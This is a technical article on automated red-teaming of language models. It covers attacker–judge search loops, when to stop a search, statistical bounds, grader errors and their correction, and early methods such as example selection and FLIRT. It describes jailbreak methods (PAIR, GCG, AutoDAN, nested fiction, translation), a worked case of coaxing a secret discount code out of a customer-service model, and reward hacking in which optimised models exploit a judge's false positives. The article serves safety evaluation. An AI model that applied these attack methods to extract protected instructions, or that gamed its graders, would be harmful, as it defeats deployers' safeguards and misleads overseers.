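# Automated red-teaming with classifier feedback: how to run the search and when to stop it

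## What automated red-teaming is and what it means to stop

Automated red-teaming is the use of software to search for inputs that make an AI system misbehave. The term "red team" comes from the US military of the 1960s, where it meant a group that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. In computer security, it came to mean thinking like an attacker to map a system's weak points, and AI developers borrowed the term from that field. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) recounts this history and finds no consensus among AI companies and researchers about what red-teaming covers or how to tell whether it has succeeded.

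*TriPlay-RL* (2026) describes the aim of automated red-teaming as replacing costly manual testing with algorithms that generate hostile inputs. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to write test inputs for another, and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. Large developers now train models specifically for this work. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the goal as a "drop-in" attacker that also works against new models and products outside its training. Such software can keep producing inputs for as long as someone pays for the computing, so testers have to decide when to stop it and what to conclude about the system if the search has found nothing.

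### The search loop

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service model whose instructions contain a staff discount code that it must never reveal to customers. A tester sets up a second language model, the generator, to write messages as a customer would. The customer-service model answers each message, and a grader scores the answer from 1 (reveals nothing about the code) to 10 (reveals the whole code).

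The first message asks about current offers. The answer lists the public sale and scores 1. The second message asks whether staff pay less. The answer mentions that a staff code exists and scores 3. The generator receives both messages with their answers and scores, and writes a third message as a variation on the second. This process repeats until an answer contains the code or the budget runs out. It is a feedback search because earlier scores change which messages come next.

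Working systems are built in much the same way. *SecPO* (2026), which trains models to withstand prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in material that a model reads), uses an attacker model and a judge model. The judge scores each attempt from 1 to 10 in whole numbers, explains the outcome and suggests a change. The attacker then writes the next attempt using a history of recent attempts, with the response and score for each.

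The system under test is the *target*. An *attempt* is one input to the target, together with the response and its grade. The *grader* turns each response into a verdict or a score. A simple text search might be enough to detect the discount code, but vaguer failures need a trained classifier or a judge model. A *goal* is one specific failure that the tester tries to produce. The retailer might list three goals: getting the model to state the code, to confirm a customer's correct guess, and to apply the discount to an order that doesn't qualify. A *campaign* is all the attempts made under one plan and one budget, across all the goals.

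Goals exist before the campaign starts, whereas the tester defines *failure types* afterwards by grouping failures that count as the same finding. Forty answers that state the code outright are one type. An answer that leaves the code in a draft order confirmation is probably another type, though it meets the same goal.

The usual summary number, the attack success rate, has a misleading name. It is normally the fraction of goals met, not the fraction of attacks that worked, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the share of goals on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If the tester makes 100 attempts at each of the retailer's three goals and only one attempt succeeds, ASR@100 is 33%, even though only one attempt in 300 worked.

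### Three decisions to stop

A tester can end work on one goal, end the campaign, or conclude that the system is safe enough. People often treat these three decisions as one because a tester may make them all at about the same time.

Once an attack succeeds, work on that goal can stop, because more attempts would only confirm the result. Deciding when to stop after a string of refusals is harder. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same input can fail once and succeed later. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) therefore runs each attack against the target many times and records the share of runs that succeed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B, a small, older open model. With one response per request, their judge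 model counted no successes, so a tester who stopped at the first refusal would have recorded none. With 100 responses per request, it counted at least one success on half of the requests, while the researchers' own informal reading put the figure at about 42%.

The tester decides when to end the campaign by weighing the effort that further attempts take against what they still find, across all the goals together. A campaign can reasonably end with some goals unmet, and it can also end early if the first day produces more failures than the developer can repair in a month.

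The conclusion that the system is safe enough is a claim about the target, while the other two decisions concern only the search. Chouldechova and colleagues separate descriptive statements from inferential and evaluative ones. "None of our 300 attempts produced the code" is descriptive. "Customers will not get the code out of it" is inferential, because it covers messages that nobody has sent. "Safe enough" is also evaluative, because it depends on how many leaks the retailer can tolerate. The search can't settle that, and Feffer and colleagues include the threshold of acceptable risk among the questions to settle before testing starts.

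A finished search does not prove that no failures remain. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the classic reason in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he remarked that one can use testing to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit, in a computer at his university, that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones.

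*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* takes an exception from the same essay. If a system has few enough possible inputs, a tester can try them all and so prove that no bug remains. Language models have far too many inputs for this. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 ten-word messages, compared with roughly 10^16 inputs for the multiplier. Even a tester who sent every message once would see only one of the many answers the model can give to each.

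A system can still be unsafe after a clean search, for two further reasons. First, the grader may miss a failure. If the text search looks for the code in capitals and the model writes it in lower case, the leak is recorded as a pass. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, argues that statistical guarantees from testing hold only for the kinds of failure that the testing tool can recognise. Drug trials that report no side effects have the same problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the detection was, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. Second, the test inputs may differ from the inputs that arrive in use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a clean result on one distribution of inputs puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless the tester has some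 reason to link the two.

Clean results can be useful evidence, and Kaur uses a worked case to argue against reading Dijkstra's remark as saying they are worthless. Suppose we want to know whether a model fails on 1% of prompts or 0.5%. Then 520 prompts with no failures carry about 1.4 times as much evidence as 520 prompts with one failure. If the rates are instead 0.01% and 0.005%, the run with one failure carries about 26 times as much evidence as the clean run. So testing can support a claim that common failures are absent, but that support weakens as the failures become rarer.

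### What fuzzing contributes

Software engineers have faced the stopping problem longest in *fuzzing*, the automatic testing of programs with large numbers of generated inputs. Miller and colleagues coined the word in 1990 for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a wider range than the program expects. A "bug oracle", the counterpart of the grader, decides whether a run has violated the security policy. Early fuzzers checked only whether the program crashed.

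Böhme describes a meeting with a security company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme set neither a required amount of fuzzing nor an acceptable residual risk, meaning the probability that the next test input reveals a failure not yet found. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience, a situation that will be familiar to red-teamers of language models.

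Fuzzers differ in what they can observe. A *blackbox* fuzzer observes only the program's inputs and outputs. The simplest kind sends random inputs and doesn't use earlier results to choose later ones. A *greybox* fuzzer also collects partial information from inside each run, typically code coverage, which records the parts of the program that the input caused to run. *Fuzzing Frameworks for Server-side Web Applications* (2024) describes the usual cycle, in which the fuzzer picks a stored input, alters it, runs the program on it, and stores the altered version if the feedback shows an error or anything else of interest. An input that reaches new code is therefore worth keeping even when nothing crashes. *Whitebox* fuzzers analyse the program's internal logic, which takes much more computation per test.

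Manès and colleagues concede that the boundaries between the categories aren't sharp, since some blackbox fuzzers also gather information about their runs. For deciding when to stop, the important difference is whether earlier results change later inputs. In this sense, blackbox testing uses no feedback and greybox testing uses partial feedback.

Sending a model a fixed list of prompts, once each, is blackbox testing. So is sending one prompt a hundred times, or rewording prompts at random, as long as the grades don't influence the rewording. The discount-code loop resembles greybox fuzzing, with the grader's score in place of coverage, even though the tester can't see inside the model. The resemblance is loose, because coverage shows that an input reached a new part of the program, while a score of 3 shows only that an answer came a little closer to one particular failure. Some attacks on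 openly available models choose the next input using gradients computed from the model's weights, which makes them closer to whitebox fuzzing.

Manès and colleagues describe a general fuzzing algorithm that includes a step for deciding whether to continue. Their example is a whitebox fuzzer that stops when it has no more program paths to discover. A language model has no comparable list of paths, so automated red-teaming cannot use this stopping rule.

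### Two formulas

Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

$$P(\text{at least one success in } N \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of producing at least one success. Reaching 95% takes 299 attempts. The chance rises because there are more attempts, even though the target is no weaker on the ninetieth attempt than on the first.

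The second formula answers the reverse question: after n tests and no failure, how high could the failure rate still be? The usual method is to find the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p the logarithm is close to −p. So

$$p_{\text{upper, 95\%}} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. After 300 clean tests, the failure rate may still be as high as 1%. If 10,000 customers a day sent messages like the test messages to the retailer's model, a 1% rate would mean 100 leaks a day. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests.

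Published bounds do not always match 3/n. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that manage computer networks, reports no unsafe actions in 240 attack runs with one safeguard in place, and an upper 95% bound of 1.58%. The rule of three would give 1.25%. The figures differ because the published one is the top of a two-sided Wilson interval, whereas 3/n is a one-sided bound.

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and that p is constant, but neither assumption is safe in red-teaming. Suppose half of a tester's goals have p = 2% and the other half are impossible. After 90 attempts per goal, the tester can expect to achieve about 42% of the goals, while the formula predicts 60% using the average p of 1%. A milder problem is that related tests are not independent. NetInjectBench has only 130 scenarios, so the 240 attack runs must include repeats, and repeats of one scenario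 tend to pass or fail together. This makes a clean result more likely than the formula implies, so the true bound is looser.

The assumption of independence fails completely in a feedback search, because the generator uses the last score to write each message. Under Kaur's rule, an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the one before, has run one trial. Three hundred clean attempts within a single discount-code campaign therefore do not give the retailer a bound of 1%. To use 3/n, the tester would have to restart the whole campaign many times with nothing carried over, and count campaigns. The bound would then apply to the chance that one such campaign gets the code out, not the chance that one message does.

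## Choosing the grader and measuring its errors

The two formulas above assume that the grader's verdicts are all correct, but every grader makes mistakes. A *false positive* is a harmless response that the grader flags as a failure. A *false negative* is a real failure that the grader doesn't flag. The grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags.

Before measuring a grader's errors, a tester has to define what counts as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish that criterion from the judge that applies it. They point out that defining unsafe behaviour as "the response contains the word hibiscus" would be precise but useless.

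### Keywords, classifiers and judge models

The cheapest grader is a list of refusal phrases, which counts an attack as a success if the response contains none of them. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 30 phrases, plus rules that treat error messages as refusals and ignore very short replies, to grade about 215,000 responses at no cost. This method gives a false positive when a model declines in words that aren't on the list, and a false negative when a model apologises and then complies. It also counts nonsense as success. Because the grade is only yes or no, it can't be used to steer a search toward refused attacks that came close to succeeding.

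Some testing tools look for signs of compliance, such as an agreeable opening. *Agentic Security* (2026), an account of building automated security tests, describes a tool that reported many successful attacks, most of which were ordinary refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model with extra training on labelled responses, such as the one that comes with HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Testers can run a classifier on their own hardware, so grading takes only computing time and the results stay reproducible. Some classifiers return only yes or no, while others return a risk score, which a search can try to increase and which the tester converts to a verdict with a threshold. Classifiers tend to do worse on responses unlike the ones in their training data.

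A judge model is a general-purpose language model that receives the request, the response and written instructions for scoring. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, published a rubric that many later studies use. The judge decides whether the response refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

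Here "refused" is 0 or 1. The judge gives the other two ratings from 1 to 5, and the tester rescales them to between 0 and 1 before averaging. A response that doesn't refuse and gets 2 for both ratings scores 0.25. Whether that is a failure depends on the threshold. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) counts any score above 0 as a failure and uses a second threshold of 0.5 for more severe failures, so this response would count as a failure but not as a more severe one.

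The StrongREJECT score is graded, but its first factor sets every refusal to zero, so a search that has produced only refusals can't use it to tell which attempts came closer. The 1-to-10 scale in the discount-code example distinguishes a complete refusal from one that gives something away. That scale is probably better for guiding the search, and StrongREJECT for the final count of successful attacks.

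Judge models cost slightly more than phrase lists. In 2024, Souly and colleagues could run and grade a dozen attacks on 313 requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. They also compared several graders' scores with the median of five human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 1,361 responses. Phrase matching overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while the HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT judge each overstated it by about 0.01. Phrase matching also tended to rank the attacks in the opposite order from people, with a rank correlation of −0.39, compared with 0.85 for the StrongREJECT judge.

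Souly and colleagues argue that attacks that get past a model's refusals also tend to make its answers worse. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the model's answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

### The Oldenburg and Chalmers comparison

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues at the University of Oldenburg and Chalmers University of Technology compared graders across eight attacks and found the same gap with translation. They tested 50 harmful requests on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B). The graders were a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, and a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which applied the StrongREJECT rubric with a threshold of 0.5. The table gives the share of the 150 request-model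 pairs that each grader counted as successes.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Refinement by an attacker model (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Suffix found with gradients (GCG) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
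| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive rewording (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Example dialogues in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first under the phrase list and the classifier, and last under the judge. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those responses contain no refusal, so the phrase list counts them as successes.

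The classifier and the judge differ in more than strictness. The classifier flags none of the nested-fiction responses, while the judge flags 37.3%. Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers selected responses. When an attack produced several, the phrase list counted a success if any one of them lacked a refusal, the judge used its highest score, and the classifier saw only one response, chosen by a separate scorer.

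The persuasion results are somewhat suspect because Qwen3-30B wrote the persuasive rewordings and later graded the responses to them. On Vicuna, it counted all 50 requests as successes, while the classifier counted 9. The judge may be right, but checking this would require human labels for the individual responses.

The ranking also changed with the number of attempts. On Vicuna, nested fiction with one response per request scored 32%, and rewriting with up to 25 responses scored 64%. When both could use at most five responses, nested fiction scored 66% and rewriting scored 16%. Rewriting was also cut from five separate searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

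The graders also gave different success rates for the 100 unchanged repeats per request described earlier. The judge's rate was 50% of requests, close to the researchers' informal 42%, but the classifier's was 80%. The phrase list's rate was 100%, so a tester relying on it would have concluded that the safeguards had failed on every request.

These targets are small, and two of them date from 2023, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models. The disagreement between graders is more likely to hold for current models, because an irrelevant answer passes a phrase list whichever model wrote it. But the researchers ran the experiments only once and did not validate the judge against independent labels, so the exact gaps between graders are uncertain.

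### How repeated attempts multiply errors

Suppose a target never fails, and the grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 200. The formula for N attempts applies to false flags as well as real successes, so after 200 attempts per goal, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. The tester would report an ASR@200 of about 63% for a target that never failed.

Measured error rates can be much higher than 0.5%. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compares its judge with human labels on 279 responses and finds false positives on 9.6% of the harmless ones and false negatives on 14.8% of the harmful ones. At that false-positive rate, a judge would wrongly count 63% of goals as broken after ten attempts each, even if the target never gave a harmful response. This figure is probably too pessimistic for a target that refuses bluntly, since a judge rarely mistakes a plain refusal for compliance.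 It also assumes that errors are independent. If a judge always misclassifies the same kind of response, the false positives will be concentrated on a few goals.

A low false-positive rate is still a problem when real failures are rare. Suppose the target fails on 0.1% of attempts, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. In 100,000 attempts there are 100 real failures, of which the grader flags 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless responses. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are real, or about 8%. In general, with a true failure rate π, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the share of flags that are real (the grader's *precision*) is

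$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

The grader's precision falls as the target model improves, even if the grader stays the same. A grader that was good enough for last year's model may produce mostly false alarms on this year's.

False negatives do less damage when attempts are repeated, at least if the misses are independent. If a goal produces three real failures and the grader has a 10% chance of missing each one, it will miss all three only once in a thousand times. Repetition doesn't help if the grader always misses the same type of failure. For example, the text search that matches the discount code only in capitals will miss it in lowercase every time.

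*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels to check how common false flags are. It attacked four open models and used a StrongREJECT classifier to pick out apparent successes. People then labelled 6,642 of these and, by the paper's counts, judged 1,437 (22%) harmful. The percentages printed beside the counts appear to be swapped. Four other safety judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced subset.

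For that last result, people labelled only responses that one grader had already flagged, so the easy refusals were missing. The result shows that the judges are poor at settling doubtful cases, but it is much weaker evidence of their accuracy over a whole campaign.

In the same work, the distortion was largest for best-of-N attacks, which make many randomly varied attempts (up to 10,000 per request) and keep the response that a judge scores highest. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per goal before counting it as broken. With the 8% precision from the example above, a tester would need about 35 flags to be 95% sure that at least one was real. This assumes that precision is the same for every goal, but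 if a goal is impossible, all of its flags are false.

### Why feedback makes it worse

Random sampling encounters the grader's errors only as often as they normally occur, but a feedback search keeps and develops whatever scores well, including messages that scored well by mistake. Suppose the retailer's model makes up a discount code when pressed. A judge that hasn't been given the real code might score the answer 8 out of 10. The generator will then write more messages like the one that led to that answer, and the search will get better at making the model invent codes instead of revealing the real one.

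Machine-learning researchers call this problem over-optimisation or reward hacking when it occurs in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with two learned scores. A large "gold" model stood in for human judgment, and smaller "proxy" models learned to imitate it. As the researchers selected or trained responses to score higher on a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

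They tried two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, one takes n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the model itself changes to produce higher scores. Let d measure how far the responses have moved from those of the original model (it is the square root of a standard measure, the KL divergence). The gold score R then followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

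where α and β depend on the proxy. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and any further optimisation makes the responses worse. Larger proxies and more training data led to less of this.

Best-of-n moves slowly along this curve. By the researchers' formula, d is about 2.4 at 1,000 samples and about 3.2 at 60,000, so taking sixty times as many samples increases d by only about 30%. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each step starts from the model that the last step produced. For red-teaming, this suggests that a generator trained on the grader's scores needs closer monitoring than one that makes many independent attempts.

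*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall also appears in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate scoring model. It criticises earlier studies for taking the proxy as given and not examining how much optimisation the data behind it can support.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicts which of a grader's errors an optimiser will find. The researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems, with an AI judge's verdict as the only reward. Some judges accept absurd answers, such as a single opening bracket. For each such pattern, the researchers multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it (the false-positive rate), and called the product *exposure*. In all 12 main runs where the model came to exploit the judge, the first pattern it exploited had the highest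 exposure, but in only 6 of them did that pattern also have the highest false-positive rate.

The errors that matter most are those the search will encounter. In one comparison, a judge accepted one pattern 90% of the time and another 61% of the time, but the model exploited the second first because it produced that pattern far more often. Overall accuracy did not predict which judge would be exploited more. Of two related judges, the model more often exploited the one that was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%).

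The exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When the model rarely solves a problem honestly, a false success is often the only rewarded answer in its group, and the training method gives it a large weight. Red-teaming a well-defended target is similar, since real successes are rare there too. The analogy is limited because the researchers had to plant the patterns in the model beforehand. Otherwise, the model almost never produced them, and no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps.

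*A Coin Flip for Safety* tracks several attacks on language models as they progress, and finds that further optimisation does not consistently raise either the harmfulness of responses, as rated by people, or the judges' accuracy. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, names reward hacking as a basic risk of the approach. To address it, the paper grades the final results with a different judge and has people check them.

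### A second grader that the search never sees

A second grader helps because it makes different mistakes. *Agentic Security* shows how to calculate the benefit. A grader's likelihood ratio is its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate, and a flag multiplies the odds of a real failure by that ratio. If two graders err independently and both must flag an attempt, their likelihood ratios multiply.

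In the earlier example, the grader with 90% sensitivity and 1% false positives had a ratio of 90, and only 8% of its flags were real failures. Suppose a second grader with 85% sensitivity and 10% false positives re-examines those flags. Its ratio is 8.5, and about 43% of the flags that remain are real failures. Combined sensitivity falls to 76.5% because each grader misses some real failures.

Adding a second grader doesn't help if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to the same underlying model are "one detector with extra latency". Different judges can also share errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when every other judge got a response wrong, the remaining judge usually did too, and in one case its accuracy fell to 17%. The best second grader therefore uses different evidence from the first. For the retailer, comparing each code with the real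 one would catch every invented code.

The second grader also has to stay outside the search. If its scores are passed to the generator or used to choose which attempts to keep, the search will start to find its errors as well.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) is the largest recent example of re-judging. It used the open-source tool HackAgent to test Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. A fast scorer guided the searches. Five judge models from five companies then re-graded each apparent success, which counted only if at least four of them agreed that it was a success. Of the 6,840 apparent successes, 3,217 (47%) passed this check.

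The share of apparent successes that survived ranged from 15.5% to 93.8% across campaigns. It was lowest for PAIR, the attack with the longest feedback loop (up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams), at 15.5% on Opus 4.8 and 29.6% on Fable 5. On the same two models, one-shot persuasion and a tree search limited to three rounds had survival rates between 54% and 60%. This pattern is consistent with longer searches finding more of the scorer's errors, but it is only suggestive because the PAIR campaigns covered only some of the requests.

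PAIR stopped searching when its scorer scored an attempt as a success. If that score was wrong, the search may have ended before it reached a real failure. A grader's false positives can therefore cause a search to miss real failures, in addition to adding false ones to the results.

| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (adaptive) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (adaptive, partial coverage) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
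| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static templates and encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The table shows confirmed successes as a share of attempts. Adaptive methods did far better than static ones, but the rows don't measure equal effort. An attempt in the tree-search row is a whole search with many messages, while an attempt in the static row is one fixed rewording, and each request received six of them. Even if all 80 confirmed static successes on Opus 4.8 fell on different requests, they would cover only 1% of the requests, compared with 8.5% for tree search. The gap is real but smaller than it appears in the table. Feedback also isn't always what counts, since persuasion without feedback worked almost as well as tree search on Fable 5.1.

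The panel's strictness affects the results. One judge confirmed 20.0% of the apparent successes and another confirmed 66.5%. On the two methods used against all three models, Opus 4.8 looks the weakest if one vote out of five is enough to count an attack as a success (10.4%, against 9.9% for Fable 5.1). If four votes are required, Fable 5.1 looks weaker than Opus 4.8 (8.2% against 5.8%). The first version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (June 2026), used a majority vote of three judges and reported 1,620 successes on Opus 4.8 and 702 on Fable 5. With five judges, the totals are 1,315 and 620.

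Franco treats all these rates as lower bounds because the panel saw only attempts that the scorer had flagged. Re-judging can remove false positives, but it can't recover failures that the scorer missed.

### Human checks and corrected rates

To find missed failures, people have to read a random sample of the passes as well as the flags. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests protections for AI agents, drew equal random samples of each. People agreed with its two judges on 94% and 98% of the sampled cases. Every disagreement was a false positive, so the sample contained no missed failures.

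Even if a sample of passes contains no real failures, the grader may still have missed many. In the example with 100,000 attempts, the grader passed nearly 99,000 responses, including 10 real failures. A sample of 300 passes would almost certainly contain none of the 10. By the rule of three, the tester could then say only that at most 1% of passes are real failures, which allows for about 990 of them. If the grader gives a score rather than just a pass or fail, the tester can get a better estimate by sampling more heavily from passes that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

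Reviewers should read whole responses. In a small sample of confirmed successes on Fable 5.1, Franco found that about a fifth began with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, and then supplied the requested content. A reviewer who read only the first lines would have called these false positives.

Attempts need a third verdict, "unscoreable", when the call returns an error or a provider blocks the response before the grader sees it. The tester should report these attempts separately. *Agentic Security* reports that many tools record them as passes, and argues that this makes the target look safer than it is, because responses that trigger a block are often those where the attack was working. Empty replies pose a similar scoring problem. In the matched comparison in Franco's study, Opus 4.8 answered 91.0% of the attempts and Fable 5 only 56.1%, but tree search succeeded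 about equally often on the attempts each model answered (10.1% and 9.7%).

With labelled samples in hand, a tester can also correct the overall failure rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flag rate}-f}{s-f}$$

The correction subtracts the false positive rate from the flag rate, then scales up the result to account for missed failures. In the example, the flag rate is 1.089%, so the corrected rate is (1.089% − 1%)/(90% − 1%), or 0.1%, which matches the true failure rate.

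The correction works well when failures are common but badly when they are rare. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 30% false positives that marks 30% of cases positive, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 human labels will bring the 95% interval below ten percentage points. When failures are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate matters much more. If the tester in the example estimated that rate as 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected failure rate would double to 0.2%. With an estimate of 1.1%, it would be negative. Estimating the false-positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 labelled harmless responses. Reading all 1,089 flagged responses would take much less work and would also show which failures were real.

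Lee and colleagues show that a grader's error rates can be measured once and reused for every model if its errors depend only on whether a response is really a failure. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, doubts that this condition holds in practice. On biology exam questions, the same grader was fairly informative about one model's answers and close to useless on another's. In one comparison, reusing the error rates across models gave a confident answer in the wrong direction. Fiedler advises measuring the grader's errors separately on each model before sharing any correction between them.

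The correction also applies to single responses, whereas ASR@N counts goals with at least one flagged response. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the whole procedure, including how it selects responses. The retailer could do this by running the same campaign against a copy of the customer-service model whose instructions contain no discount code. That copy has no code to leak, so any report that it revealed the code would be a false positive, including those that the search had steered towards.

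## Using the grader's feedback to direct the search

Search methods differ in how much the grades influence the next attempt. At one extreme, the tester generates every input in advance and uses the grades only to sort the results. At the other, the tester uses each grade to update the model that writes the next input. More feedback usually raises the share of attempts that succeed but tends to make the successes more alike.

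### Four methods from 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) compared four red-teaming methods on a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the test questions, and a smaller version of it, trained on labelled conversations, graded the replies for offensiveness.

The simplest method was generate-and-filter. The researchers gave Gopher a one-sentence instruction to list questions and sampled half a million different ones. The chatbot answered each question, and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (about 3.7%) as offensive. The researchers stopped sampling when they had as many unique, valid questions (those containing a question mark) as they wanted, regardless of how the chatbot replied.

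Example selection uses the grades once. The researchers drew five questions from the graded half-million and added them to Gopher's instruction as examples, so that it would write more like them. The chance of drawing a question x depended on r, the classifier's probability that the reply y was offensive:

$$\Pr(x)\propto e^{\,r(x,y)/T},\qquad T=\tfrac{1}{10}$$

A question whose reply scored 0.9 was therefore e^8, or about 3,000, times as likely to become an example as one whose reply scored 0.1. The examples changed with every draw, and the new questions were about as varied as the originals but elicited offensive replies more often. Fine-tuning Gopher on the questions that had worked raised the success rate by a similar amount but produced less varied questions, even though the researchers limited training to a single pass to preserve variety.

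Reinforcement learning uses every grade. The generator writes a question, the chatbot replies, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring questions more likely. In one experiment, the reward was −log(1 − r), where r was the classifier's estimated probability that the reply was offensive. The reward was 0.7 when r was 0.5 and 4.6 when r was 0.99, so near-certain failures received much higher rewards than doubtful ones. A penalty discouraged the generator from drifting too far from its starting point. With the weakest penalty, over 40% of the questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the generator mostly repeated one hypothetical scenario that worked. With the strongest penalty, its questions were about as difficult and as varied as those written by paid human adversaries.

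A tester who looked only at success rates would prefer the generator with the weakest penalty, which succeeded more than ten times as often as generate-and-filter. But if all the "invisible" questions count as one failure type, that generator may well have found fewer types than generate-and-filter did.

Perez and colleagues also write that if none of the generated questions causes harm, the target is probably at low risk on the distribution of questions tested. That distribution can be narrow. Only 2.3% of the generate-and-filter questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of the human adversaries' questions, so the two sets tested rather different situations.

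### Updating the examples during the search

Example selection needs a large graded pool before it can begin, whereas *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) starts with a handful of hand-written examples and updates them as the search proceeds. The generator writes a new input in the style of the examples, the target responds, and a classifier grades the response. If the response is a failure, the new input can replace one of the examples. The generator needs no training. The loop ends after a set number of rounds (1,000 in the main experiments).

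The researchers tested several rules for deciding which example to replace:

- "First in, first out" removes the oldest example. After a few successes none of the hand-written ones is left, and the search may drift from its original aim.
- "Last in, first out" replaces only the newest example and keeps the others as an anchor.
- "Scoring" replaces the lowest-scoring example if the new input scores higher.
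- "Scoring, last in first out" replaces the newest example only if this improves the score. If a long time passes with no replacement, it forces one.

The table gives results against Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with two image classifiers as graders. The last column is the estimated number of distinct successful inputs in 1,000 rounds, calculated by multiplying the success rate by the share of unique inputs.

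| Rule | Successful | Unique | Distinct successes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 85.2% | 57.1% | 490 |
| Scoring, last in first out | 69.7% | 97.3% | 680 |
| Last in, first out | 63.1% | 94.2% | 590 |
| First in, first out | 54.2% | 40.3% | 220 |
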